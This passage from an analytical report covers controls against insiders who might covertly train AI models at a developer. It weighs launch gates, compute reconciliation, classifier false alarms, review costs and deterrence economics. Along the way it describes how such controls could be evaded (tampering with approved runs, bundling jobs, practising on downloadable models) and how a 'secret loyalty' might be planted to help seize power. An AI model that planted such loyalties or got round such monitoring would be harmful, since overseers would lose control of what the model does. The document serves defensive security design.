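The laboratory can also study its false alarms as carefully as analysts usually study real ones, which Erbacher (2022) recommends in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across types of work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work, chosen to be hard to tell from training, and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. By this crude measure, 101 of them looked like training, including language models reading long prompts. If one team's evaluations account for half the alarms, the laboratory could train the classifier to recognise them. Exempting that team would be a mistake, because an insider could then run covert jobs under its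 name.

### Checking approvals makes a different kind of error

Since most training inside a developer is legitimate, checking whether a job has an approval is more useful. The developer can do this exactly from its records, without setting a threshold, because a valid approval either exists for that person and job or does not. If the records are correct, reconciling jobs against approvals never flags an approved job as unapproved.

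In the hypothetical day of reconciliation described earlier, about forty jobs had no valid approval. If one of them were a covert run, each would have a 2.5% chance of being it, about eight times the chance for a job flagged by the classifier. Most of the other 39 would be real breaches of a minor rule, so the laboratory could reduce their number by making the rule easier to follow, without weakening the check. The check would still miss an approved run that had been tampered with.

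The remaining errors come from the records themselves, and mislabelled jobs are probably the most common. An engineer copies last week's launch script and forgets to change the project number, so the gate refuses the job or charges it to the wrong team. The submission tool could fill in the number from the engineer's current project folder. This would prevent honest mistakes and make deliberate mislabelling stand out, because someone would have to overwrite the default.

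Refusals caused by expired approvals are easier to predict. Suppose the laboratory's 1,400 daily jobs other than evaluations run under 200 approvals, each lasting 90 days. About two approvals expire each day, and each covers seven jobs a day. If nobody renewed them in time, the gate would refuse about 16 legitimate jobs on the first day after expiry, and more for every day the renewals were late. A warning a week ahead would prevent most of these refusals. Automatic renewal would prevent all of them, but approvals would then never expire, so it is better to send the approver a renewal request that shows the project's recent use.

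Wrong size estimates are the hardest to remove. It is safer to let a job that runs over its estimate draw on its project's unused hours, which keeps the total fixed, than to tolerate overruns of, say, 20%. In the earlier example of a grant of 168,000 accelerator-hours, that tolerance would allow an extra 33,600 hours, enough for 700 covert fine-tunes.

### What each mistake costs

A wrongful refusal costs a researcher time at once. A false alarm costs a reviewer time later and, in large numbers, attention. The two costs can be compared by treating the same forty paperwork mistakes in different ways, again with invented times:

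| What happens to each job | Time per job | Total for forty jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The gate refuses it and shows the error, and the researcher corrects it | 5 minutes of the researcher's time | 3 hours |
| The gate refuses it, and the researcher waits for a person to lift the refusal | 4 hours of waiting | 160 hours |
| The job runs, and a reviewer asks about it afterwards | 15 minutes for the reviewer and 5 for the researcher | 13 hours |

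A wrongful refusal wastes less time than a false alarm if the researcher can correct it alone, and more only if someone else has to act. Researchers can do other things during a four-hour wait, so 160 hours overstates the loss, but a wait in the middle of a line of experiments may set the work back by more than four hours.

If the system shows researchers the error, insiders see it too. This hardly matters for an expired approval, but if the job requested weights that the person's project has never used, the message should say only that someone from the security team will be in touch.

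The main problem with false alarms is getting people to read the 300th as carefully as the first. If the laboratory had only two reviewers, 306 alarms a day would leave them about three minutes for each. With forty alarms a day, they would have 24 minutes for each, enough to open the program and look at the data. Money is a smaller problem. At 15 minutes each, 306 alarms a day would take 76 hours of reviewers' time, which at $150 an hour comes to about $4.2 million a year, a small sum for a company with 100,000 chips.

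Wrongful refusals also draw more complaints than false alarms. A researcher whose job is wrongly refused will complain that afternoon, and a senior one may get the rule loosened. Nobody complains when a reviewer closes an alarm too quickly. A laboratory that judges its controls by complaints will therefore believe that the launch gate is the problem, even if its reviewers stopped reading alarms properly months ago. To check their work, it could have a second reviewer repeat a few closed cases each week and compare the answers.

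### The price of waiting for a person

Suppose the laboratory had a person spend ten minutes on each job before it started. That would take

20,000 jobs × 10 minutes ≈ 3,333 hours

or about 417 eight-hour working days of labour every day. Jobs also arrive at weekends, so with five-day weeks the laboratory would need about 580 full-time reviewers. Google already pays a bill of this kind for its software. As Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, report, developers there made about 20,000 changes to the code each workday, the same as the example laboratory's daily jobs. More than 25,000 people shared the reviewing and spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on it. This implies about 80,000 hours a week for 100,000 changes, or 48 minutes per change. The estimate is probably high, since the average leaves out people without data for all five of the weeks sampled, but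 it suggests that ten minutes is optimistic for a careful review.

Code review at Google also does more than protect against insiders. According to the early employee who introduced it there, its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand. A reviewer at the example laboratory learns little by comparison from reading a job request, and the laboratory probably has a tenth as many people to share the reading.

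Reviewing only the largest jobs needs far fewer people. If the laboratory reviewed its 100 largest each day, at ten minutes each, it would need about two reviewers. But the chips may now stand idle during the wait. If each job uses 256 chips and the scheduler holds them for the four hours it takes to get an answer, the loss is

100 × 256 × 4 = 102,400 accelerator-hours

or about 4% of the cluster's daily supply. At €2 per accelerator-hour, the price that *EngGPT2* assumes for older chips, this would cost about €75 million a year.

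Most of that loss is avoidable. A scheduler has to collect 256 free chips before a large job can start, and it wastes chips only if it collects them before the approver has answered. If the job joins the queue only after approval, other jobs use the chips in the meantime and the laboratory loses almost nothing. Better still, the approver can decide while the job queues. On a busy cluster, a job that would have waited four hours for chips anyway then loses no time if the approver answers within those four hours.

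To control small covert fine-tunes, the laboratory would still need the rule based on access to its best weights, which affects many more people and requires more frequent decisions. Whether researchers would put up with that depends on how quickly reviewers can answer.

### How fast review can be

Sadowski and colleagues studied Google's logs of about 9 million code changes, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44 engineers who had recently had a change reviewed. The median review took under four hours from beginning to end. Earlier research at other companies found median times to approval of 14.7 to 19.8 hours on three Microsoft projects and 17.5 hours at AMD. The median change at Google altered only 24 lines and had one reviewer, and over 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections.

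The survey suggests that people accept review when it is this quick. All 44 engineers agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only 24 said their most recent review was a good use of their time. Six disagreed, and only two said its comments had found a bug. The least satisfied had made tiny changes, or changes needed only to trigger another process. A researcher who has to get approval for a 20-minute test would probably feel the same.

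These results may not carry over to training jobs. Sadowski and colleagues did not interview research scientists or developers who deal with security reviewers, and both groups matter more here than ordinary programmers. Most of the people who ran the study worked for Google, and the respondents chose to take part. A programmer can start another code change while waiting for a review, but a researcher's next experiment often depends on the result of the last.

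The interviews also revealed that some people delayed reviews or withheld approval to make a colleague change their behaviour. Someone who approves training runs could do the same to a rival's project. These delays would look like caution, so a laboratory should track how long each approver takes with each team.

Some waiting serves no purpose. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) finds that code changes are also delayed after a reviewer accepts them, because someone still has to merge them. It proposes merging each change automatically on acceptance. A launch gate could likewise queue a job as soon as an approver agrees, so that a job approved overnight does not have to wait for the researcher to wake up.

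The same paper suggests that reviewers respond sooner to small changes and to people whose earlier changes succeeded. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it would also benefit an established insider. An approver may answer a senior researcher with a good record within minutes and with little thought. The laboratory could let good records speed up routine requests but ignore them for requests that involve its best weights.

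### Whether outside approval makes work safer

Quick review by a colleague is the mildest kind of prior approval. Many large organisations instead send important changes to a board or a senior manager outside the team, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) is a survey of almost 1,000 people by DORA, a research group that studies how companies deliver software. It sorted respondents' teams by how often they released changes, how long changes took to reach users, how often changes caused faults, and how long repairs took. In the lowest-performing group, changes took between one and six months to reach users, and 46% to 60% of them caused faults.

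Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in that lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that went wrong. But respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best group, which suggests that uncertainty about how to get approval causes some of the harm.

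The survey cannot establish that the approvals caused the poor performance. As DORA itself observes, an organisation whose releases keep failing may add approvals in response, and this would produce the same pattern. The faults in the survey are also overwhelmingly accidents. A board that does not understand a change well enough to spot a bug might still deter an engineer who would have to lie to it. DORA accepts that no one person should control a change from beginning to end, and recommends review by a teammate together with automatic limits, for example on how much a change may add to computing costs.

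DORA's explanation of the harm seems likely to apply to training jobs. When every change has to wait for approval, people save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. Researchers would likewise bundle twenty experiments into one request. The approver would struggle to understand any of them, and an insider could hide an unauthorised run among them. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, also warns against putting all changes through the same process, because reviewers then have too little time for the risky ones. It advises organisations to make the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. A laboratory that did this would need fewer emergency overrides.

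In *Implementing technology change*, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. This does not show that the boards were useless, because major changes are harder. Firms whose oversight arrangements had been in place for over a year had fewer incidents.

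A high approval rate is also hard to interpret, because most requests are honest. If one training request in 10,000 came from an insider, a perfect approver would approve 99.99% of them and an approver who read nothing would approve 100%, a difference too small to detect in a month of decisions. The FCA's figures on emergency changes are a more useful warning sign. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA linked them to old technology more than to impatience with the normal process, but a laboratory where a fifth of jobs started by override would in practice have no gate for those jobs.

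### A block that worked too well

Unlike surveys and company records, a randomised trial can separate the effect of a control from the effect of the kind of organisation that adopts it. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that tested whether software should warn doctors about a dangerous prescription or all but refuse it. The prescription combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that makes serious bleeding much more likely in patients who take both.

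The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. One group kept the usual practice, in which a pharmacist raised the drug combination with the clinician. In the other, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". Over about six months the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these set off an alert. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts in the blocked group, compared with 13.5% in the usual-practice group.

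The university's ethics board then ended the trial early. Four patients in the blocked group had gone without a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The blocked group had 194 alerts, so about one in fifty led to a serious delay. Before the trial, the board had hesitated to let anyone keep the usual practice because it thought the block was obviously effective.

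The fourfold difference is encouraging for someone designing a launch gate. People mostly carry on after a warning but often stop when carrying on takes effort. A gate that only displayed "this job has no approval" would probably change little. The result is less relevant to a determined insider, since the clinicians had no reason to deceive the software. Even among these clinicians, more than 40% of the alerts in the blocked group did not have the intended effect.

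Delaying an experiment is rarely as serious as delaying a medicine, but some training jobs are urgent. If a deployed model started helping users with something dangerous, the team fixing it might need to fine-tune the company's best weights within hours, and a strict gate would hold that kind of job for a person's decision. Such cases would be few and easy to miss in averages. The trial's researchers found such delays by following up individual patients, and a laboratory could similarly check what happened to every refused job that later proved legitimate.

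The trial also shows how hard it is to count wrongful refusals. It counted a case as a success if the drug was not reordered, yet some of those patients needed both drugs. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that about 300 patients a year receive the pair, sometimes for good reason. A laboratory that counted every abandoned job as a stopped insider would make the same mistake, because it would include legitimate researchers who were discouraged and gave up.

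### Being watched and having to explain

Compute accounting doesn't make staff wait, but they know that someone is recording what they run, and they sometimes have to explain it. If a laboratory has 2,000 technical staff and reconciliation produces forty unmatched jobs a day, each person will have to explain a job about seven times a year on average, usually because an approval had expired. If reviewers also followed up all 306 of the classifier's daily alarms, each person would face, on average, more than one extra inquiry a week.

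The average does not show how uneven the burden would be. It would fall most heavily on researchers who study how models can go wrong, because they deliberately train models to behave badly. In the job records alone, Lamerton and Roger's experiments on secret loyalties look exactly like a real attempt to give a model one. A laboratory that questioned these researchers every time would discourage the research it needs to recognise a secret loyalty. It should give these projects an explicit approval that describes the unusual data they will use, so that a reviewer can check the data against the description without questioning the researchers.

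How the laboratory asks about a job also matters. A call from a security officer sounds like an accusation, while an automatic message that an approval ran out yesterday, with a button to renew it, is only a reminder. It would be better to save calls for cases where the records leave something unexplained. Staff may also object less to some records than to others. Rahman and Tajdari's method never reads the code or the data. Keeping a copy of everything a job read is far more intrusive, and the laboratory could require two people to agree before anyone opens a copy.

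Preventive controls may also damage motivation, since they take decisions away from people who are used to making them. Accounting researchers have studied this since at least 2012, when Christ, Emett and colleagues compared preventive and detective controls by experiment in *The effects of preventive and detective controls on employee performance and motivation*. In *The effects of different types of internal controls on self-control*, Allen, Heninger and colleagues (2019) studied a question closer to insider risk, whether the type of control affects people's self-control or ethical judgement. They compared preventive controls with detective controls that gave feedback either immediately or after a delay. In three experiments with 462 participants, they found no significant difference in self-control and no effect on ethical judgement.

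This is mildly reassuring for a laboratory that worries about making its staff resentful and so more likely to misbehave. But if the participants were divided evenly among the experiments and the three types of control, each group had about fifty people, and a comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation. An experiment is also short, whereas a researcher works under a launch gate for years. Most important, the laboratory is worried about one person in several thousand rather than a small change in the average employee, and it can't learn anything about someone so rare from an experiment of this size.

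### Security against speed

Developers decide whether to accept these burdens on researchers while racing one another. In a 2026 Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had been raising security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. One concern was that anyone with access to the company's code could also see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

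OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and hostile states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared code does not contain model weights. Most of the critics in the story are anonymous, and they complain mainly about who can read what, not about who can start a training job. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, which suggests how much engineering time postponed security work can take up later.

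Nobody has published a measurement of how much a launch gate slows an AI developer down, but the earlier figures suggest a range. If the laboratory left chips idle during every large review and lost 4% of its capacity, a project that needed the whole cluster for 90 days would finish about four days late, a delay that leaders would notice if they believed a rival was a week behind. If the laboratory approved jobs while they queued, the delay would be too small to distinguish from ordinary failures and restarts. At least for large runs, much of the conflict between security and speed therefore depends on how the laboratory designs its reviews. The conflict is harder to avoid in research on the best weights, where each wait interrupts someone's train of thought.

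According to the Reuters story, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract employees and partly because they expect open discussion to produce breakthroughs. Restrictions on reading code and documents conflict directly with this culture. Controls on training jobs conflict with it much less, since a researcher who needs approval to fine-tune the best model can still read about a colleague's experiment and discuss it with them.

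## Whether certain detection deters an insider

A developer that does not want to slow its researchers down could leave out the launch gate and rely on compute accounting alone. Every job would start immediately, and staff would know that reviewers would trace any unapproved job to whoever submitted it. If that deterred everyone, there would be no unapproved runs to find, and it would not matter that reconciliation can take two days.

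### The case for records instead of locks

The computer scientist Butler Lampson argues in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004) that physical security depends mainly on the threat of punishment, and that computer security should too. A competent burglar can open the locks on most front doors. Houses are fairly safe anyway, because burglars risk prison and the lock only has to make the attempt troublesome. Applying this to computers requires accountability, which means the system must verify who is using it and record what they do, so that each action can be tied to a person.

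The economic version comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a crime is worth committing if

Y > p × f

where Y is the gain, p is the chance of punishment and f is how bad the punishment is, measured in money. A theft of $10,000 is not worth a 20% chance of a punishment that the thief would pay $100,000 to avoid. Only the product of p and f matters to such a thief, so a government could halve its police force and double its sentences without changing the incentive. Durlauf and Nagin use a model of this kind to weigh the cost of catching more offenders against the cost of imprisoning them for longer.

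For this reasoning to protect a laboratory that has no launch gate, four things have to be true:

- The records capture every use of the chips.
- Someone acts on the records.
- The insider believes that both of these are true.
- Punishment can still reach the insider when the job comes to light.

### What studies of deterrence have found

Research on crime supports the idea that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*, which summarises a line of reviews that includes his own from 2013. He picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. The one with the strongest effect was a randomised trial in which courts threatened people who had not paid their fines with a short but nearly certain jail term, and many of them paid.

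Longer sentences did much less to deter crime. Under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced 25 years or more for another serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on killings. Two studies of young people who had just become old enough for adult courts, where punishment is harsher, found no clear drop in offending.

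A bulletin from the US National Institute of Justice, drawing on Nagin's 2013 review, adds that even draconian punishment deters poorly if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. This suggests that a developer would gain more from better reconciliation than from harsher penalties in its employment contracts. But the evidence comes mostly from street crime and unpaid fines. A well-paid engineer probably plans further ahead than a car thief and has more to lose from an arrest alone. Nagin notes that informal consequences, such as the loss of social and economic standing, may far outweigh the formal sentence.

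The best experiment on auditing is closer to the laboratory's situation, because it involved officials misusing resources they legitimately controlled. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants averaging about $8,900 per project. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of being audited. After the grants were awarded but before construction began, some villages, chosen at random, were told that government auditors would certainly come.

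To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug holes at ten random places in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The missing money was the difference between the resulting cost estimate and what the village claimed to have spent. It averaged about 24% across the study, and the certainty of an audit reduced it by about eight percentage points.

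This is good evidence that people respond to a higher chance of detection even where corruption is common. But in villages that knew the auditors were coming, almost 20% of the spending was still missing. Olken suggests this is because most of the auditors' findings concerned procedures, and few would have proved a crime. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the audits did not punish. An insider at a laboratory could similarly switch from running an unapproved job, which reconciliation would flag, to tampering with one that was already approved.

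### Whether a record leads to action

Compute records capture nearly everything an ordinary researcher runs, but they can miss runs by an engineer who administers the machines. Tampered runs and runs approved by leaders also leave records that look legitimate, so better chip-hour accounting will not make detection certain for the insiders behind them.

Even a complete record does nothing until a person acts on it. Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is a chain of probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and then the chance of conviction after an arrest. The equivalent chain at the example laboratory, with invented figures, might look like this:

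| Step | Chance that it succeeds, if the earlier steps did | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The records capture the job | 95% | 95% |
| A reviewer opens the case | 80% | 76% |
| The reviewer sees through the insider's explanation | 70% | 53% |
| The response team locks the files before anyone uses them | 50% | 27% |

No single step looks bad, but the system stops about one plan in four, even though its designers might describe it as nearly certain to record the job. Société Générale's checks on Kerviel mostly failed at the third step, because staff raised alarms 93 times but accepted his answers.

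The people who review the records may also have reasons to stay quiet. Olken notes that if monitors are corruptible, more auditing may only move money from the official to the monitor. Inside an AI developer, the larger worry is that a reviewer might want a promotion from the person whose job they are checking. This is one reason to send the records to someone whose career does not depend on the project.

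Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the monitoring. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it included an anonymous comment form with the invitations. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither measure reduced missing spending much on average. The comment forms helped when schools distributed them without involving the village government, which might otherwise have passed them mainly to its supporters. A laboratory that wants staff to report suspicious training runs should likewise run the reporting channel outside the management chain, because staff will not report an executive to that executive's own office.

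### Making the insider believe it

Deterrence depends on what an insider expects the controls to do, which may differ from what they would do. If a laboratory reconciles its compute records thoroughly but its staff don't know this, it will catch insiders without deterring them. Most honest staff will never see the system catch anyone, so they have little reason to form an accurate view of it. An insider whose expired approval drew no response for weeks may conclude that nobody checks approvals.

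Olken's auditors dealt with this by visiting one village in each audited subdistrict during construction, to show that the threat was real, and presenting the results at a public meeting. A laboratory could publish how many unmatched jobs reviewers investigated each month and how long each inquiry took, without naming anyone. If it published only the number of job records it keeps, staff would not learn whether anyone reviews them.

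Game theorists have worked out whether announcing checks helps or hurts. In an inspection game, an inspector decides whether to check and another player decides whether to break a rule. Suppose a check costs the laboratory $100, an unapproved run that nobody checks costs it $10,000, and a check always stops the run in time. Suppose also that the insider's gain from an unchecked run equals the punishment for a checked one.

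If each side chooses without knowing what the other will do, no fixed choice is stable. If the laboratory never checks, the insider will cheat, and if it always checks, the insider will not, which makes the checks a waste. The stable outcome is for both to choose at random. The laboratory checks half the jobs, which gives the insider equal chances of a gain and an equally large loss. The insider cheats 1% of the time, so that skipping a check costs the laboratory as much on average as doing one:

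0.01 × $10,000 = $100

The laboratory therefore loses an average of $100 per job.

If the laboratory announces that it will check slightly more than half the jobs, and keeps its word, cheating loses on average. The insider therefore complies, and the laboratory pays only a little over $50 per job. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir explain this advantage of committing first in their survey *Inspection Games* (2002). The laboratory should announce the rate but keep secret which jobs it will check.

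A promise to check compute records is hard to keep, because once staff comply, the checks find nothing and a manager looking for savings will want to cut them. If staff expect the cut, the promise no longer deters them. Giving the checks a fixed budget that research teams cannot reduce would make the promise more believable.

Announcing the rate does not require publishing the method. The telemetry classifier did worse against an attacker who had studied an earlier version, so reviewers should keep the details of how they recognise training confidential.

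### What the law can do to an insider

Punishment for misusing an AI developer's systems starts with dismissal, which ends the person's access and perhaps their career in the field. Criminal law can go further, as a recent case at OpenAI illustrates, although that case concerned eavesdropping, not a training run.

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder on 30 September that someone had plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room about two days earlier. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI then installed one, which filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television, according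 to the FBI's account in *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026). In the same article, OpenAI says it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights.

Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury had heard the case by early December 2026. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him on the day of his arrest.

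Officials described the arrest as a matter of national security, but the charge is much narrower. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors acknowledged in November that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A week later, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory.

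Secretly recording other people's conversations is a crime whatever the recordings are for, so prosecutors could act without proving a larger plan. It is less clear what crime an unapproved training run would be. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against computer misuse does not cover people who use their legitimate access for an improper purpose. An engineer who had permission to use both a model and the chips might therefore not break that law by fine-tuning the model. A launch gate or a written rule about which weights each project may use would at least make it clearer that the engineer had gone beyond their permission.

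Copying the weights out of the company is easier to prosecute, because the law treats valuable company secrets as property. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, The Indian Express reports. He had faced up to ten years in prison on each of the four counts in the original indictment, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

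Prosecutors alleged that Ding began copying files in May 2022, but Google did not notice until December 2023, 19 months later, according to CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. The law could still punish him, and the FBI arrested him in March 2024. The threat of punishment evidently had not deterred him, possibly because he thought Google would not notice. The indictment alleged that he moved the text through a note-taking application and converted it to PDF files to avoid discovery.

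Punishment also depends on the insider staying where the law can reach them. Prosecutors opposed Alfozan's release, saying that he and his family had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. A judge released him in November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors asked the court later that month to detain him again, arguing that his contacts with Saudi officials gave him a reason to leave. Whatever the facts of this case, an insider with a foreign government's protection has less to fear from an American court, and an insider could get that protection more easily by offering a capable model in exchange.

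### When success removes the punishment

An insider who wants power over a state does not need to escape abroad, because success would bring control of the police and courts that could otherwise punish the insider. On a smaller scale, a chief executive who takes full control of a company can dismiss the staff who investigated the training run.

Let G be the insider's gain if the plan succeeds, S the cost of the sanction if it fails, and d the probability that detection and response come before the plan pays off. Suppose for now that a plan nobody stops always succeeds. The insider's average outcome is

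(1 − d) × G − d × S

This is negative, so that the attempt is unattractive, only if

d > G ÷ (G + S)

| Gain compared with the sanction | Chance of stopping the plan in time needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times as large | 83% |
| 20 times as large | 95% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

Someone who hopes to rule a country may value success many times more than avoiding prison, so the laboratory would have to stop nearly every such plan in time to deter them. Harsher punishment helps little, because if they value success 20 times as much as avoiding punishment, doubling the punishment lowers the share of plans the laboratory must stop only from 95% to 91%.

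The formula also separates certain detection from timely detection. Suppose the laboratory reconciles its records daily and never misses an unapproved job, but the six-hour fine-tune finishes and the model leaves the company before anyone looks. Detection is certain but comes too late, so d is zero. If the copied model is enough for the plan to succeed, the records will help investigators reconstruct what happened but will not have prevented it.

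An ordinary thief is in a different position, because late detection still counts. If a laboratory has a 10% chance of stopping a theft in time and an 80% chance of catching the thief afterwards if it does not, the chance of catching the thief at some point is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

If arrest also takes away the proceeds, this figure replaces d in the formula, and the prospect of arrest deters anyone whose gain is less than about 4.5 times the sanction. The same records, with the same 10% chance of acting in time, would deter someone seeking power only if the gain were less than a ninth of the sanction.

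Another problem is that the insider chooses the plan. The laboratory might have a 99% chance of stopping a covert large run and almost no chance of stopping a small fine-tune in time. A rational insider will choose the fine-tune if it serves their purpose, so the relevant d is the lowest among the plans that would work. Averaging d over all kinds of run would make the laboratory look much safer than it is.

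The economist Steven Shavell compared rules with later punishment in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, while regulation makes them take precautions beforehand. Shavell favours liability on two grounds, that people usually know more about their own activities than a regulator does and that liability costs little to administer because it operates only when harm occurs. He favours regulation on two others, that those responsible may be unable to pay for all the harm and that they may escape being sued.

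The considerations favouring liability apply to most research jobs in a laboratory. A researcher knows better than an approver what an experiment is for, and reviewing the few suspicious jobs afterwards takes less work than reviewing every job beforehand. The considerations favouring regulation apply to a seizure of power, since no sanction could match the harm and the person responsible might never face one. Shavell concludes that society should use both liability and regulation. For a laboratory, this supports a launch gate on jobs that could serve a bid for power, such as those that can alter and save the most capable weights, and later checks on the rest.

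Parking by United Nations diplomats in New York shows how people behave when others record their misconduct but can't punish it. Police ticketed the diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity meant that the city could not make them pay. Fisman and Miguel, in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), found that diplomats from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt accumulated significantly more unpaid tickets. In 2002 the city gained the power to confiscate diplomatic licence plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

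The tickets had always been an accurate record, but they had little effect on many diplomats until they carried a sanction. Diplomats from less corrupt countries mostly behaved well even when they faced no penalty, and most of a laboratory's staff would probably do the same. But a developer cannot rely on the norms of its average employee to stop the rare employee who wants to take over a country.

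### Whom the threat can still deter

The argument so far applies to an insider who wants great power and can get it alone with one covert run. Few insiders are likely to fit that description. Most would have more modest aims, such as selling a model, impressing a future employer or using company chips for a private project. Their gains are small compared with a lost career and a possible prison sentence, and they can still be punished months later. Reliable records could deter most of these people without hindering research much.

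However, the checks have to be frequent enough. If the example laboratory relied only on the spot check described earlier, re-running 300 jobs a day, each job would face a 1.5% chance of selection. By the formula, that would deter someone planning one small fine-tune only if the gain were less than about a sixty-fifth of the sanction. Matching every job to an approval is a much stronger deterrent, because an unapproved job is then likely to appear on the list.

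Plans to seize power can also fail by themselves, and the formula above ignores this. Let q be the chance that a plan nobody stops in time actually succeeds. If it fails, investigators can still find the insider through the records and punish them. The overall chance of success is (1 − d) × q, and the attempt is unattractive if

(1 − d) × q < S ÷ (G + S)

If the gain is 20 times the sanction, the right-hand side is 4.8%, so a plan with less than a 4.8% chance of working is unattractive even if the laboratory has no chance of stopping it in time. For a plan with a 10% chance of working, d only has to exceed 52%, instead of 95%.

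Late but certain detection helps deter even people who want power, because it makes punishment more likely if they fail. Without records, a failed plotter might keep their job and try again. The deterrent is weaker for insiders who overestimate their chances, and people who attempt coups may be unusually optimistic. It also weakens as AI systems become more capable, because a stronger model makes the plan more likely to succeed. A leader who can block the inquiry after a failed attempt can also avoid some of the punishment.

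Accomplices are another weak point for the insider. An accomplice usually gains less than the leader but risks a similar punishment, so a chance of detection that would not deter the leader may well deter the accomplice. If a plan needs five people and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A laboratory can make staff more likely to report an insider's plan by protecting those who do, including those who have already helped with it. But an insider can avoid the risk of being reported by deceiving colleagues about what a run is for. AI systems that write code and run experiments can also replace human accomplices, and Forethought's scenarios depend on this change.

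Early steps offer further chances to intervene. A secret loyalty probably needs several trial runs, and at that stage the insider has gained nothing and remains within reach of punishment. If the insider needs ten trial runs on the laboratory's chips, and reviewers have an independent 20% chance of exposing the plan after each one, the chance of stopping it before the final run is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

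This would deter an insider whose gain was up to about eight times the sanction. The calculation assumes that reviewers treat an unapproved trial run as serious. If they only ask the insider to renew an approval, the insider faces no penalty for the trial runs.

An insider can reduce the risk by practicing elsewhere. Lamerton and Roger installed their narrow loyalties in Qwen models that anyone can download, so an insider could develop the method at home or on rented chips and use the employer's cluster only once, for the last step, which would still require the employer's own weights. The employer would then have one chance to intervene, and may have only a few hours to do so.

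A launch gate also has a deterrence problem. If a refusal has no consequence, S is zero, and under the formula only a 100% chance of stopping the plan deters the insider. The insider then has reason to keep trying any gate that makes mistakes, as the earlier calculation of 50 attempts illustrated. As with records, deterrence requires someone to investigate refusals and a sanction that the insider expects to face. A refused job has one advantage over a recorded one, because the insider has not yet obtained the model. The laboratory can therefore take a week to investigate and still punish someone who has gained nothing.

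## Choosing and testing a combination of controls

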